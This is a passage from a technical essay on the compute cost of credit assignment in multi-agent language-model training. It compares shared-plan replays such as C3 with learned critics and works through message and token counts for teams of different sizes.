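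C3 saves tokens because its runs share plans. For each problem, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor answers each one four times, for a total of 10 messages. Eight independent runs would take 16 messages, so C3 uses 37.5% fewer, and its token saving is almost exactly the same. In a three-agent team, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and 40% fewer than MAGRPO.

This arrangement credits each of the Reasoner's plans using four continuations and compares the Actor's answers only with other answers to the same plan. Chen and colleagues don't report a version with only one of these changes, so the Actor's better comparisons may account for much of the gain. Those comparisons would be easy to combine with a critic, because the verifier scores the last agent's message immediately, without a continuation, and only the earlier agents would need the critic.

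### Counting the cost

Whether a critic saves time depends on how long it takes to collect the experience it replaces. If a simulator runs 10,000 steps per second and a critic takes 5 seconds to judge a run of 25 steps, training with the critic proceeds at about 5 steps per second. The critic would then have to cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2,000 to save time. If the agents are real robots that take one step per second, a run lasts 25 seconds and the critic adds 5, so it saves time if it removes more than a sixth of the runs. These numbers are invented, but the published evidence for critics in simulated worlds comes from grid worlds, which resemble the simulator in this example.

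The number of calls also depends on the method. If LLM-MCA trained for 250,000 steps in runs of 25 steps and judged one run per call, it would make 10,000 calls. LCA made 4,400 calls for the same number of steps in Two-Switch, all to build its scoring network. Because LCA builds that network only once, longer training would add calls for LLM-MCA but not for LCA.

For language-model teams, the comparison between a critic and replays changes with the length of the chain. Suppose a designer tests every message in a run of $K$ agents, with $n$ alternatives per message and $c$ continuations of each. The team then writes

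$$nK + nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

messages. With four alternatives and four continuations, that is 24 messages for two agents and 760 for ten. A critic reads the ten messages once and writes ten scores. In a two-agent team, though, a critic can't compete with C3's arrangement on tokens, because the team would write all 16 messages and the critic would then have to read them.

Comparing token counts can also mislead because the critic is often much larger than the agents, and a token from a 70B model takes roughly 17 times the computation of a token from a 4B model. Input tokens are also cheaper than output tokens, so a critic that reads a long record and returns a few numbers costs less than its token count suggests, while one that writes a page of explanation for every agent may cost more than the team it evaluates.

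The critic's compute also includes the replays used to check it, which add little in a short chain. Training a two-agent team on 7,500 problems, with five passes and eight runs per problem, produces 600,000 messages. Testing the critic at 300 of the first agent's decision points, with four alternative messages and four continuations of each, takes 20 messages per point. The total of 6,000 is 1% of the training messages, so a designer could repeat the test several times during training. For the first agent in a ten-agent chain, the same test takes 44,400 messages, and its results would be mostly noise unless the designer ran many more continuations.
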